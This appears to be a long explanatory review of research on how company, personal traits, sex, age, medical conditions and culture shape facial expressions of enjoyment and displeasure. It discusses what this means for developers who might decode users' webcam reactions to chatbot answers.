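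Some of the extra smiles were probably responses to the other children. A recording can therefore show more smiles when children watch together without revealing much more about what they think of the cartoon.

The children who smiled most in company also weren't reliably the ones who smiled most alone. The number of times a child smiled in a pair correlated .73 with the number in a group, but only .14 with the number alone. With only twenty children, these correlations are imprecise. Still, a developer who has measured how much someone smiles among friends shouldn't assume the same baseline applies when that person is alone.

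Addyman and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Antony Chapman in which seven- and eight-year-olds listened to funny recordings through headphones. The children laughed and smiled least when alone, more beside a child who wasn't listening to anything, and most beside a child who was listening to the same recording. In a later experiment, two other children, who were working with the experimenter, looked at each other instead of at the participant. The more they did this, the less the participant laughed and smiled. Having other people in the room may therefore do little to increase someone's laughter and smiling if those people ignore them.

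People also laugh and smile less when alone in everyday life. When students kept diaries of their laughter and smiles for a week, they were more than 30 times as likely to laugh in company as alone, and more than six times as likely to smile. These ratios overstate the effect of having an audience, because other people also say funny things.

### The mouth and the brow

An audience affects some parts of the face more than others. *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions* (Heesen, Szenteczki and colleagues, 2024) recorded 80 people in the UK through their webcams as they watched amusing, frightening and neutral film scenes, either alone or next to a friend, relative or partner. Software tracked 18 facial movements.

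Heesen and colleagues found no robust effect of company on movement across the whole face, although they had expected an increase. Their model's best estimate was an increase of 0.55 (95% credible interval −0.36 to 1.47), so the data were compatible with a sizeable increase or a small decrease. When they looked at each movement separately, people in company raised their lip corners and cheeks more and moved their mouths and jaws more. Most brow and eyelid movements hardly changed, although people blinked more strongly when alone.

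The explanation may lie in how the brain controls the face. Each side of the lower face is controlled mainly by the opposite half of the brain, while the upper face is controlled by both halves, and people seem to have more voluntary control over the lower face. Heesen and colleagues suggest that movements of the mouth, cheeks and jaw are more likely to be signals to others, and movements around the eyes involuntary signs of feeling. They limit this claim to emotional situations, because people also use their brows in conversation, for instance to show they haven't understood something.

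Being alone may therefore reduce frowning less than it reduces smiling. Fridlund's brow readings are consistent with this, though his cheerful tape gave students little reason to frown. A lowered brow can also be a sign of concentration, which a reward model could mistake for disapproval.

Average movement was also very slight. On an intensity scale that goes up to 5, people who watched alone averaged 0.18 for neutral scenes, 0.22 for frightening ones and 0.27 for amusing ones. The averages in company were 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. These numbers are low partly because they include many movements unrelated to laughing at a film. But lone viewers averaged only 0.09 higher for amusing scenes than for neutral ones, less than half the standard deviation of the scores. Software that relied on overall movement would have trouble detecting whether a lone viewer was watching a comedy.

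Gestures changed more clearly. People covered their mouths, touched their faces or made other expressive hand movements during 17% of amusing scenes when alone and 29% in company. The figures for frightening scenes were 19% and 35%. A hand over the mouth may be a useful sign of emotion, but it also hides the lip corners from the camera.

Most participants were white women studying in the UK, so the pattern may not hold for other groups. They also sat beside their companions instead of facing them, and looked directly at them in only 15% of trials. Heesen and colleagues think the possibility of being seen was probably enough to produce an audience effect.

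### When company suppresses expression

Company can also reduce smiling, depending on who is there. In *Smiling in Pain*, Kunz, Prkachin and Lautenbacher (2013) studied why some people smile when something hurts. They applied heat to the lower legs of both partners in 50 couples. Half of the stimuli were three degrees above the person's pain threshold and half were three degrees below it. Each person was tested under three conditions: alone, facing their partner, and facing an experimenter.

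People smiled in 19% of the painful trials overall. They smiled most in front of their partners and least in front of the experimenter, although they rated the painful heat about the same in all three settings. Kunz and colleagues think that people in pain smile to strengthen their bonds with others and so secure support, and a partner is a more natural source of support than a stranger running an experiment.

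The setting also changed how much a smile revealed about pain. People who were alone or with their partners smiled more at painful heat than at mild heat, but in front of the experimenter, people smiled about equally at both. A system that read smiles as approval would have wrongly concluded that people with their partners liked the painful heat.

In a separate experiment with 63 students, Kunz and colleagues kept the experimenter in the room but hid her face behind a computer screen in one condition. Hiding her face did not significantly affect smiling, perhaps because the students still knew that someone was there.

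Company may also affect positive and negative expressions differently. Heesen and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Wagner in which people talking about their own experiences showed more positive expressions about good ones, and fewer negative expressions about bad ones, when a stranger was present than when they were alone. Heesen and colleagues did not find this pattern in their own data, perhaps because their participants sat with people they knew. Cultures also differ in which expressions are acceptable in front of whom.

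Someone who hides a reaction can still enjoy the event almost as much. In their first two experiments, Mitschke and colleagues asked people to suppress their smiles while listening to jokes. Smiling activity fell sharply, but the average funniness rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 2.27 to 2.25 in one experiment and from 2.01 to 1.89 in the other. Neither change was significant. A lawyer who reads a chatbot's joke during a meeting could keep a straight face and still find it very funny.

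Distraction works differently because it may reduce enjoyment as well as smiling. When people searched a poster for hidden objects while listening to jokes, they smiled less and gave lower ratings, with the average falling from 2.01 to 1.60. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so boredom with the jokes could explain some of the drop. But a user who is doing two things at once may smile less partly because they enjoy the answer less.

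After each joke in a third experiment, 41 people saw a short recording of someone either laughing or keeping a neutral face. Seeing someone laugh raised the average rating from 2.07 to 2.41 when people could react freely, and from 1.93 to 2.25 when they were trying not to smile. In that second condition, they still smiled on 14% of trials after seeing someone laugh, compared with 8% after seeing a neutral face.

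The recorded audience changed how funny the jokes seemed, whereas Fridlund's did not significantly change reported happiness. One likely reason is that his students sat silently without looking at each other, while the people in the recordings reacted to the joke. A companion's laughter can therefore affect both the listener's feelings and their facial expression, and video of the listener can't separate the two effects.

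### Whether a machine counts as an audience

People usually read a chatbot's answers alone, and most of these experiments found the weakest smiles when people were alone. A system trained on people in company could easily mistake a lone user's still face for indifference. However, users might treat the chatbot as someone to smile at. They would then show more, but some of their smiles would only be polite.

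In the most direct test, *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) interviewed 40 students for an imaginary job over a computer's loudspeakers. They told half that the interviewer was a person in another laboratory and the other half that it was an artificially intelligent program. Both groups heard the same recorded questions, in a voice distorted enough to pass for either, while a hidden camera filmed them.

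Students who thought their interviewer was human smiled more than those who thought it was a computer, with average scores of .132 and .084 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also made more effort to fill silences. The two groups did not differ significantly in the emotions they reported or in how much they liked the interviewer. Aharoni and Fridlund concluded that the smiles were communications to the interviewer, and that a computer did not merit the same social treatment.

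The difference is more striking because many students in the "human" group suspected that the interviewer wasn't human. But the experiment shows only that a computer had less effect as an audience than a person did. No students answered written questions without an interviewer, so we can't tell whether the computer drew more smiles than no audience would have. Aharoni and Fridlund also suggested that a computer might need a much richer voice and appearance to get the same reactions as a person. Today's assistants have better voices and can respond to what a user says, but the experiment used a fixed recording, so it can't show how much those improvements matter.

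People can look less happy after a robot stops looking at them. In *Robot Comedy Lab* (Katevas, Healey and Harris, 2015), a life-size humanoid robot performed stand-up comedy at the Barbican Centre in London in August 2013. The robot looked at randomly chosen audience members while software scored the happiness on their faces. Their average score was 45.1 both before and during the robot's gaze, and fell to 42.1 after it looked away. A punchline raised the average by about the same amount, from 44.2 to 47.1.

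Katevas and colleagues had predicted this because they assumed that audience members direct their expressions at the robot. But the score did not rise when the robot started looking at someone, though the same assumption implies it should have. Audience members were also surrounded by other people, who may have noticed whom the robot was looking at. The result is evidence that people respond to a robot's attention, but it doesn't show much about how someone would react alone with a robot at home.

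Other studies with robots leave the same gap. In *The Effect of Robot Attentional Behaviors on User Perceptions and Behaviors*, people talked to a small humanoid robot in a simulated health care visit and smiled about 9–12% of the time in all four robot behavior conditions. When the robot told them something about itself, 47% laughed, compared with about 20% in the other conditions. The study did not compare the robot with a screen or an empty room. In *Behind the Robot's Smiles and Frowns* (Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2018), people played a strategic game with or against an android and reacted to what its expressions meant for the game instead of copying them. They used the android's face as a source of information, but this doesn't show that they made their own expressions for the android to see.

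People don't always smile more, even when they believe a real person is watching. In *The effect of being watched on facial EMG and autonomic activity*, Hietanen, Kylliäinen and Peltola (2019) had 44 people look through a window at someone who either smiled or kept a neutral face. In one condition, a fake one-way mirror led participants to believe that the other person couldn't see them. Their cheek activity differed more between the smiling and neutral faces when they thought they were visible. But this seemed to be because they responded less to the neutral face, as their responses to the smile did not differ between the conditions.

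Fridlund suspected that nobody alone in a psychology laboratory feels sure of being unobserved, so the experimenter and equipment such as cameras may have served as an audience even for students who came alone. *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* (Phaf and Rotteveel, 2023) describes an experiment in which people smelled pleasant and unpleasant odours. They made easily recognisable faces when they knew someone was observing them, but fewer when a hidden camera filmed them alone. They rated the odours similarly in both conditions.

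A camera that people know about could have the opposite effect. The psychologist Fritz Strack has suggested that it makes them self-conscious and less willing to express their emotions. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from research on whether moving the face into a smile makes people feel happier. In a meta-analysis that Phaf and Rotteveel discuss, the effect was 0.17 standard deviations when people knew about a camera and 0.24 when they did not or there was no camera, a difference that could be due to chance. In Phaf and Rotteveel's own exploratory analysis, knowing about the camera seemed to weaken the effect when people were alone and strengthen it when an experimenter was present. They suggest that an on-screen message that a camera is filming may feel like surveillance, while a friendly experimenter who explains the camera may make it feel harmless.

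Developers who want to learn from users' faces will usually have to tell them about the camera, so people who were secretly filmed smelling odours are a poor guide to how users would behave. A more relevant experiment would have people use a chatbot alone, with the camera visibly on, and give them all identical answers, but tell only some of them that the chatbot can see their faces.

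## Stable differences in how much people show and how readable they are

Two people can read the same answer alone, like it equally and still make different facial expressions. Some of this difference is chance, but some recurs whenever they react to something. A decoder that doesn't account for the lasting part will keep making errors about the same users.

### Four ways in which people differ

People differ in their resting faces, how much their faces move, which movements they make, and what those movements mean. The table shows invented readings, on a scale from 0 to 5, for five viewers who each see one answer they dislike and one they like.

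| Viewer | Lip corners, disliked answer | Lip corners, liked answer | Inner brows, disliked answer | Inner brows, liked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Eve | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a developer builds a decoder from recordings of people like Ana, who raises her lip corners when she likes something. Ben reacts as she does, but his mouth turns up at rest, so the decoder wrongly classifies his neutral face as mild pleasure. Chloe smiles at the same answers as Ana, but only a fifth as strongly. Dev raises his inner brows when he is pleased and hardly moves his mouth. Eve smiles when an answer is bad, as most of the students did at the broken web form, and keeps a straight face when she is satisfied.

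Rescaling a person's readings means subtracting a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Subtracting 1 corrects Ben's readings, and multiplying by 5 corrects Chloe's. No rescaling helps with Dev, whose lip corners don't move, or with Eve, whose liked answer would still get the lower score. For these two, the decoder has to learn a different link between movement and liking from examples of their reactions paired with their actual opinions.

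Even for Chloe, rescaling helps only partly, because it multiplies measurement errors too. If the software's readings are typically off by 0.3, the error after rescaling is 1.5, almost as large as the difference of 2 that the decoder has to detect. Her smiles are therefore still harder to detect than Ana's, even though they are now on the same scale.

Misread resting faces are a practical problem. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* excluded seven of its 158 participants because the software's scores for their facial movements were abnormally high throughout. A manual check of the recordings showed that the software had mistaken eyebrow shapes and makeup for raised inner brows, and therefore for sadness, naturally large eyes for fear, and the shape of a lip for disgust. Subtracting each person's resting score might have saved some of these recordings. Companies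 can't exclude users whose faces the software misreads, as researchers can.

### Expressivity as a trait

*Expressivity* is how much a person's face moves in response to events. Psychologists often measure a related quality with the Berkeley Expressivity Questionnaire, which James Gross and Oliver John developed in the 1990s. People report how strongly they feel the impulse to express emotions and how easily others can see what they are feeling. Their answers depend on how well they know their own faces, so some researchers measure facial movement directly.

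Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller (2024), in *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, measured facial expressivity with software that counted how often, how long and in how many different ways people moved their faces. In their first study, 52 people each had a video call with a researcher who was pretending to be another participant. The two chatted, argued over a bonus after the researcher demanded 80% of it, and chatted again after the participant learned that the other person would rate the participant's likeability. Participants' expressivity in the two friendly chats correlated at .82. Their expressivity in the argument correlated at .61 with that in the first chat and .59 with that in the second.

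The second study used recordings of 1,315 Americans in unscripted video calls. The analysis produced two scores, one mostly for how often people moved and the other for how varied their movements were. A person's score in one conversation correlated .74 (frequency) and .59 (variety) with their average across conversations with other partners. Differences between people explained 58% of the variation in the frequency score and 32% in the variety score, while the identity of the partner explained less than 1% of either. People smiled about 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so smiling 16% or 64% of the time would not have been unusual.

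Expressivity is less stable over longer periods. For people whose first and last conversations were at least four months apart, the correlations were .55 and .36. A developer who records a user's normal range may therefore need to record it again after several months. The developer could not estimate that range from a personality test either. Extraverts moved their faces more, but five personality traits together explained only about 1% of the variation.

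Smaller studies had already found stable habits of expression. *Individual differences in facial expression* (Cohn, Schmidt and colleagues, 2002) compared recordings made four to 12 months apart and found that people's expressions were about as stable as their reports of their emotions. Facial behaviour alone identified people at rates similar to those of a commercial face recognition system of the time. *Dynamics of facial expression* (Schmidt and Cohn, 2001) measured 195 spontaneous smiles from 95 people and found stable differences between people in the other movements that accompanied their smiles.

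However, the conversations that Kavanagh and colleagues studied all had a human partner, so they don't show whether the same people are expressive when they read alone. Among the preschool children who watched cartoons, how much a child smiled in company poorly predicted how much that child smiled alone.

### Expressive people and readable people

*Readability* is how accurately others can tell what a person feels or prefers. Researchers who study the person being read call it *sending accuracy*. Those who study the observer use the term *empathic accuracy*, the match between what a person reports feeling and what someone else thinks they feel. Much early research looked for unusually perceptive observers, with little success.

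Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008) tested both sides at once in *It Takes Two*. They filmed people describing the most positive and negative events in their lives that they were comfortable discussing. The speakers then watched their own recordings and moved a slider to show how good or bad they had felt at each moment. Thirty-three observers watched 20 clips each and used the same slider to guess the speaker's feelings. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the two sets of ratings over the course of a clip.

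Accuracy averaged .47 but ranged from −.82 to .99. Observers who described themselves as more empathetic were hardly more accurate (a correlation of .04). The speaker's expressiveness score on the Berkeley questionnaire predicted accuracy better, at .21. Empathy helped observers when the speaker was very expressive, but it made no difference with the least expressive speakers. More expressive speakers did not report stronger emotions, so they weren't easier to read just because they felt more.

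A correlation of .21 leaves about 96% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and the clips came from only 11 speakers, so a few unusual people could have changed the result. Observers could still read the least expressive quarter, with an average accuracy of .34, and could tell their happy stories from their sad ones.

But the observers could hear those stories. *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy* (Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner, 2009) reports an average accuracy of only .21 for a second group, who watched the clips without sound, and .31 for a third group, who heard the sound without the picture. Webcam video of someone reading is closest to the silent condition, except that the reader isn't trying to tell anyone anything.

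In the silent clips, expressive speakers were easier to read only when they talked about negative events. Coders who watched without sound rated how intensely each speaker showed emotion. These ratings correlated .57 with speakers' questionnaire scores for negative events, but only .01 for positive events. Zaki and colleagues attribute this to display rules. Nearly everyone smiles when telling a happy story, so smiling doesn't distinguish expressive speakers from reserved ones. Reserved speakers hide their distress more, so a calm face is weaker evidence of contentment in them than in someone who usually shows displeasure.

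Kavanagh and colleagues found that people who moved their faces more were no easier to read, although observers thought they were. They asked 176 people to watch silent clips from the first set of video calls and judge, for example, whether the person disapproved of the unfair offer or found a deliberately bad joke funny. They then compared these judgments with what the people in the clips had reported. North and colleagues also found that rated expressivity did not predict readability when observers guessed people's preferences.

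The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. On the Berkeley questionnaire, people report whether others can see what they feel, which is nearly the same as rating their own readability. Kavanagh and colleagues counted movements, whatever their cause. A man who raises his eyebrows, grins and purses his lips through every conversation would get a high score for movement without revealing when he is pleased. With only 47 people in the analysis, Kavanagh and colleagues could have missed a modest link. But a developer could easily repeat their observers' mistake, since a lively face produces plenty of data whether or not the data reflect what the person thinks.

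### Different movements in different viewers

A small study of a video lecture gives the most direct evidence that people differ in which movements they make and in what those movements mean. In *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Whitehill, Bartlett and Movellan (2008) tested whether software could estimate from a student's face how hard a lesson was. They joined seven clips into a 200-second "lecture" that included excerpts on physics and philosophy, a silent tutorial on mental arithmetic, a barely audible recording of Sigmund Freud, and a teenager telling a funny story very fast.

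Eight students and university staff watched a video lecture while a webcam tracked 12 facial movements and, separately, smiling. They could speed up or rewind the video, and they expected a quiz with a penalty for taking too long. Afterwards they watched the lecture again at normal speed and continuously rated its difficulty from 0 to 10. Whitehill and colleagues listed the three movements that correlated most strongly with difficulty for each viewer. Several of these movements were associated with higher difficulty ratings in some viewers and lower ratings in others.

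| Movement | Increased with difficulty | Decreased with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the brows (AU4) | Viewer 1 (.42) | Viewer 6 (−.55) |
| Stretching the lips (AU20) | Viewer 3 (.66) | Viewer 4 (−.51) |
| Raising the upper eyelids (AU5) | Viewers 3 (.45) and 8 (.19) | Viewers 2 (−.34), 4 (−.47) and 6 (−.65) |

Whitehill and colleagues expected people to lower their brows in concentration when the lecture got harder. Viewer 1 did, but viewer 6 did the reverse. A decoder that weighted these two viewers equally would detect almost no relation between brow movement and difficulty, although the relation was fairly strong in each. The most consistent sign was blinking, which six of the eight viewers did less during harder parts. This agrees with earlier evidence that people blink less when they are interested or thinking hard.

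Because the viewers differed so much, the researchers trained a separate model for each one. They divided every recording into segments of about 15 seconds, trained on alternate segments and tested on the rest. The predictions correlated with the viewer's ratings at .42 on average, ranging from .24 to .85. For predictions of how fast the viewer wanted to watch, the average correlation was .29. One of the weaker results occurred because the software lost track of viewer 2's face for long stretches.

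These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a new lecture. Some clips lasted more than 40 seconds, so training and test bands often came from the same clip. A model could score well by learning how someone happened to look during the physics excerpt. The opposite signs are also less certain than they appear, because difficulty changed slowly and there were only seven clips. A viewer who happened to frown through one hard clip could produce a large correlation. A second lecture would have shown whether viewer 6 always relaxes the brows when the material gets hard. The study supports the idea that people have personal codes, but it can't show how common or lasting they are.

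### Women and men

The largest body of evidence on group differences comes from advertising research. McDuff, Kodra and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions*, recruited 2,106 people in France, Germany, the UK, the US and China to watch ten advertisements each at home while their own webcams recorded them. The researchers excluded the 12% who said they felt uncomfortable, which left 1,862 people. The recording conditions were unusually close to those in which people use a chatbot, but the exclusion removed the people a camera was most likely to inhibit.

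The stereotype that women are more expressive than men holds for only some facial movements. Women smiled in 26.0% of recordings and men in 19.7%, and women's smiles lasted longer. Women also raised their inner brows slightly more often, which psychologists associate with sadness and fear. But men furrowed their brows more often, in 22.0% of recordings compared with 19.3% for women.

As Scientific American's *Are Women More Emotionally Expressive Than Men?* points out, the viewers did not report what they felt. Women may have smiled more because they liked the advertisements more. Men's furrowed brows may have shown annoyance, confusion or concentration.

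*Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (June 2026) compared the two in 148 Korean adults. During funny videos, women showed stronger positive expressions than men but did not report significantly more joy. During frightening videos, women showed more negative expression and reported more fear. During sad videos, they reported more sadness but did not show significantly more of it. The gap between expression and reported feeling depends on the emotion, so a single correction for sex would fail.

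The study also reports that men's faces tracked their fear ratings, with a correlation of .31, but women's did not, with a correlation of .11. This is weak evidence of a sex difference, because with about 75 people in each group, correlations this far apart could easily arise by chance even if the true correlation were the same for both sexes.

In both studies, the differences between the sexes were small compared with the differences among people of the same sex. In about 65% of random pairings of a woman's recording with a man's from McDuff and colleagues' data, both people smile or neither does. The gap is wider in the Korean study, which removed much of the momentary noise by averaging each person's expressions over many videos. A randomly chosen woman showed more positive expression during the funny videos than a randomly chosen man about 68% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.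 Sex accounts for about 10% of the variation in how the 148 people rank on positive expression, and about 17% for negative expression during frightening videos. The rest is variation among people of the same sex. A developer could therefore predict very little about a user's facial behavior from the user's sex.

### Older adults

Age seems to affect how closely facial expressions match feelings more than how much the face moves. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* (Sato and Saito, 2024) lists nine studies that found no difference between older and younger adults in how strongly they expressed emotions, seven that found weaker expressions in older adults, and four that found stronger ones. One study found both weaker and stronger expressions.

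Only three of the studies they found had compared how closely expressions followed feelings in younger and older adults. In one, people rated how pleasant they felt from moment to moment while watching a neutral film clip and clips meant to arouse anger, sadness, contentment or amusement. Their brow muscles became more active as their feelings became more unpleasant, but the link was weaker in older adults. In another, people ate flavoured gels, and the activity of a chewing muscle followed enjoyment less closely in older adults. The third study found no age difference during sad films, but people rated how activated they felt instead of how pleasant, and facial movement tends to track activation less well.

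Sato and Saito speculate that a looser link may help older people cope with emotions. Whatever the cause, rescaling would not correct for the looser link. If an older man frowns as much as his granddaughter but his frowns follow his displeasure less closely, his readings are already on the right scale but are less informative. Three studies are too few to say how much accuracy a decoder would lose.

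### Parkinson's disease, facial palsy and autism

Some medical conditions change facial expression far more than sex or age does. Kavanagh and colleagues cite research linking unusual expression in autism, Parkinson's disease and facial paralysis to social difficulties. That research does not measure how well a decoder would work for people with these conditions, but each condition would probably cause a different problem.

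Parkinson's disease often reduces spontaneous facial movement, so a person can be delighted and look indifferent. Rescaling helps if small movements remain and the camera can detect them. If the face stays still, rescaling can't help, and the developer would need another signal, such as the person's words.

Facial palsy weakens or paralyses facial muscles, usually on one side. Someone with a paralysed left cheek may smile fully on the right, which software trained on symmetrical faces could misread as a smirk. The two-electrode method of measuring smiles would record nothing from the paralysed cheek. A decoder for this person should rely on the side that moves, so it needs to change which movements it uses as well as how it scales them.

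Kavanagh and colleagues mention research suggesting that autistic people's social difficulties could be related to being less readable to others, so part of the difficulty may lie with the observer. Low readability means only that observers guess badly. A person's expressions may still follow their feelings consistently in a way that strangers don't recognise. A decoder trained on that person could then do better than people do. If the expressions vary without any relation to the feelings, no decoder will succeed.

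Studies of ordinary viewers can't settle such questions, because they often leave out the people whose facial expressions are most unusual. The Korean researchers admitted only adults with no history of psychiatric or neurological illness and with low scores for depression and anxiety. Zaki and colleagues note that depression and schizophrenia are both associated with reduced expression. In Kavanagh and colleagues' first study, no participant reported a medical condition that affected facial movement. The people in these studies therefore probably differ less from one another than a company's users would.

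## Cultural differences in showing and reading reactions

Culture can affect both how people show their reactions and how others read them. For example, Japanese viewers might smile less than American viewers at a joke they enjoy just as much, and an American might mistake a Japanese viewer's slight smile for indifference. Developers of software that recognizes facial expressions can run into both problems at once, because the people who label faces to train the software may live in a different country from the people who use it.

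### Friesen's experiment

The best-known evidence for display rules comes from Wallace Friesen's unpublished 1972 dissertation. A hidden camera filmed 25 Japanese and 25 American students as they watched a neutral travel film and stressful films of surgery and accidents. When the students watched alone, the two groups reacted similarly. Matsumoto's *Culture and Emotional Expression* reports a correlation of .88 between the groups in how often coders identified each emotion in their faces. With an experimenter present, the Japanese students smiled more than the Americans and showed fewer negative expressions.

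Ekman took this as evidence of a display rule that tells Japanese people to mask negative feelings in front of an authority figure. Many later accounts describe the experiment as a simple comparison between watching alone and watching with an experimenter. *Cultural similarities and differences in display rules* (Matsumoto, 1990) describes it this way and credits the experiment with documenting that display rules exist.

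But *Inside-Out*, by Crivelli and Fridlund, reports that the students watched the films in three conditions: first alone, then with the experimenter, and finally in a replay during which they answered questions. The Japanese and American students differed only during the questions. If this account is right, the experimenter's mere presence had no effect, and the Japanese students may have been smiling out of politeness to someone who was talking to them.

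In *Facial Expressions*, Ekman (1999) gives a different order, in which the interview came second and the groups differed only afterwards, when they watched the stressful films with the experimenter. He explains that the interview wasn't unpleasant enough to give the Japanese students much to mask. The two accounts can't both be right, and Crivelli and Fridlund say Ekman's contradicts the dissertation.

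Fridlund also objected that nobody had shown that the two groups felt the same emotions. The students reported their feelings afterwards, but Ekman never analysed the reports, because he expected display rules to distort them too. He relied on earlier research in which the films had produced the same physiological responses in Japanese and American viewers. This suggests the films were about equally stressful in both countries, but it doesn't show that the students felt the same with an experimenter in the room, since the two groups may have had different attitudes to authority.

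Ekman ignored the reports because culture could shape what people say they feel as well as what they show. If it does, self-report is not a neutral standard for comparing a decoder's accuracy across countries.

Later evidence for display rules is somewhat better. Matsumoto describes a 2001 experiment in which people he classes as collectivistic masked negative feelings in front of a higher-status experimenter, while individualistic people did not. The collectivistic group also masked positive feelings, so an observer could miss their approval as well as their disapproval.

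Some display rules may apply almost everywhere. At the 2004 Olympics, none of the judo fighters who lost a final smiled when the match ended. Yet 54 of the 56 medallists photographed at the medal ceremonies, silver medallists included, smiled as they received their medals.

Ekman later accepted that some people may follow display rules even when alone, so a webcam recording of someone at home may still reflect cultural influence.

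### At home and in a research facility

The setting can reverse a difference between cultures. Girard and McDuff, in *Historical heterogeneity predicts smiling*, summarise a 2017 study they carried out with Rana el Kaliouby. Webcams recorded 740,984 people in 12 countries as they watched television advertisements, either at home or in a market research facility, and software measured how much they smiled and furrowed their brows. The researchers compared these measurements with each country's score for individualism, which is high where people see themselves as independent and low in *collectivist* countries, where they see themselves more as members of a group.

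People from more individualist countries furrowed their brows more overall. They also smiled more when watching in the research facility, but at home, people from more collectivist countries smiled more. This may be because people from collectivist countries hold back more among strangers than at home.

Because of this pattern, a developer can't correct for culture with one number per country. The table shows invented figures for the share of time viewers spend smiling at advertisements they like equally.

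| | Research facility | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Individualist country | 10% | 5% |
| Collectivist country | 5% | 8% |

A developer with recordings only from the facility would double the smiling scores of viewers from the collectivist country. Applied to the home recordings, this correction would raise their score from 8% to 16%, more than three times the individualist country's 5%. The uncorrected scores were closer to the truth. Averaging the two settings gives 7.5% and 6.5%, and a correction based on those figures would still leave large errors in both settings.

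The correction therefore has to depend on the setting as well as the country. It also has to differ between smiling and brow furrowing, because the two did not follow the same pattern. The viewer's sex may matter too. McDuff and colleagues studied people watching advertisements at home and found that the share of recordings with a smile was 8.8 percentage points higher for women than for men in the US, but only 5.7 points higher in the UK. They caution that people in different countries watched different material.

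Affectiva, which sells software for testing advertisements, created separate emotion norms for each region because people express emotion differently across cultures, according to its paper *Does Facial Coding Generalize Across Cultures* (2017). Regional norms suit a company that tests every advertisement in similar conditions, but they would be less reliable for an assistant that people use at home, in an office and on the train.

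### Immigration history and smiling

Girard and McDuff extended this work to 866,726 people in 31 countries, all recorded in research facilities. Their smile detector was based on a large set of webcam videos. At least three trained coders labelled each frame, and a certified coder checked the labels. The researchers trained the software on 80,000 frames showing 4,000 people, then tested it on videos of other people. Its estimates of how long each person smiled matched the human labels with a reliability of .83, compared with .91 among the human coders.

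For each person, the researchers took the advertisement during which that person smiled for the largest share of the time, then averaged these shares within each country. The averages ranged from 1.7% in Indonesia to 12.5% in the US. Japan averaged 2.8%, China 3.4% and Brazil 7.8%.

People smiled more in countries with a diverse history of immigration. Girard and McDuff measured this diversity by counting how many countries had contributed to the present population since 1500, which gave 83 for the US and 1 for Japan. The logarithm of this count correlated .56 with average smiling. When the researchers considered six national characteristics together, only this one had a statistically significant association with smiling. A country with twice the count of another would have average smiling about one percentage point higher. The proposed explanation is that people from different cultures could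 not rely on shared customs to understand one another, so they benefited from showing their feelings openly.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. The estimate of the effect was based on only 31 countries and was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from .07 to .96 standard deviations. Egypt had a count of only 2 but the second-highest average, 10.9%. Each country also had its own advertisements, so Americans may have smiled more partly because theirs were funnier. Results for other national characteristics conflict. Girard and McDuff found less smiling in densely populated countries, but an earlier study of 84 Olympic athletes found that those from such countries were more expressive.

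### The same expressions at different strengths

People in different countries might make the same expressions more or less strongly, or make different expressions for the same feeling. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, using 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos of births, funerals, practical jokes, pets and other subjects. The viewers also reported their emotions. Most of the 1,332 who took the survey in English came from North America and Europe, and another 61 people took it in Japan.

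Human raters and a neural network scored each recording for how strongly the face seemed to express various emotions. The researchers trained one model to use these scores to predict Americans' average reported feelings about each video, and another to do the same for Japanese viewers. They then tested each model on data from the other country. They repeated the test after rescaling each score within each country by subtracting the country's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

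| Training country | Test country | Correlation before rescaling | Correlation after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Japan | .01 | .67 |
| Japan | US | .54 | .61 |

Models trained and tested in the same country reached .70 in the US and .80 in Japan. The American model did not work on Japanese faces until the researchers adjusted for intensity, and then it worked almost as well as it did on American faces. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were more than 60% stronger in North America and Europe than in Japan. A separate check found more physical movement in the North American and European faces, so the raters had not simply overlooked Japanese expressions. Adjusting for intensity made almost no difference in comparisons among the US, Canada, the UK, Poland and Portugal.

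These correlations describe averages over many viewers of the same video. A single American viewer's face predicted the average American's feelings with a correlation of only .26, and the figure for a single Japanese viewer was .14.

The instructions also told viewers to use their faces expressively, because people in a pilot study had said they held back. The recordings are therefore not purely passive cues, and without the instruction, more of the Japanese viewers' reactions might have been too faint to rescale. The Japanese results also come from just 61 people, who watched an average of 274 videos each.

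A much larger study, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2020), also found similarities across the world. It used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each type of expression tended to appear in particular contexts, and 70% of this pattern was the same across 12 world regions. The study shows that people make similar faces at similar events, such as weddings, but it did not ask people what they felt, so it does not show that a guest who smiles is enjoying the wedding.

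### Country and individual

Even when countries differ greatly on average, knowing a person's country may do little to help predict how that person will react. Girard and McDuff's six national characteristics together explained 47.6% of the variation in average smiling among 31 countries, but this figure excludes differences among the 866,726 people within those countries. The national averages had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. If people within each country differed with a standard deviation of 10 points, a figure invented for this example, country would account for 2.5²/(2.5² + 10²), or about 6%, of the variation among people. Immigration history, which explains about a third of the variation among countries, would account for only about 2%.

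Cowen, Brooks and colleagues estimated how much of the information about feelings in a person's face is specific to that person. They compared how well a viewer's reported feelings could be predicted from the viewer's own face, from the face of someone in the same country watching the same video, and from the face of someone in the other country. About 24% of the information in the viewer's own face was also available from a foreigner's face, a compatriot's face added another 6%, and the remaining 70% was specific to the viewer. A figure caption in the paper gives 19% and 11% instead of 24% and 6%, but the individual share is 70% in both cases.

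Knowing a user's country therefore adds little to what a decoder can learn from the user's own face. The decoder still has to adjust for how intense the user's expressions are, because a model trained on Americans can fail completely in Japan without that adjustment. But it can make the adjustment from the user's own recordings, which also reflect lasting differences in how expressive people from the same country are.

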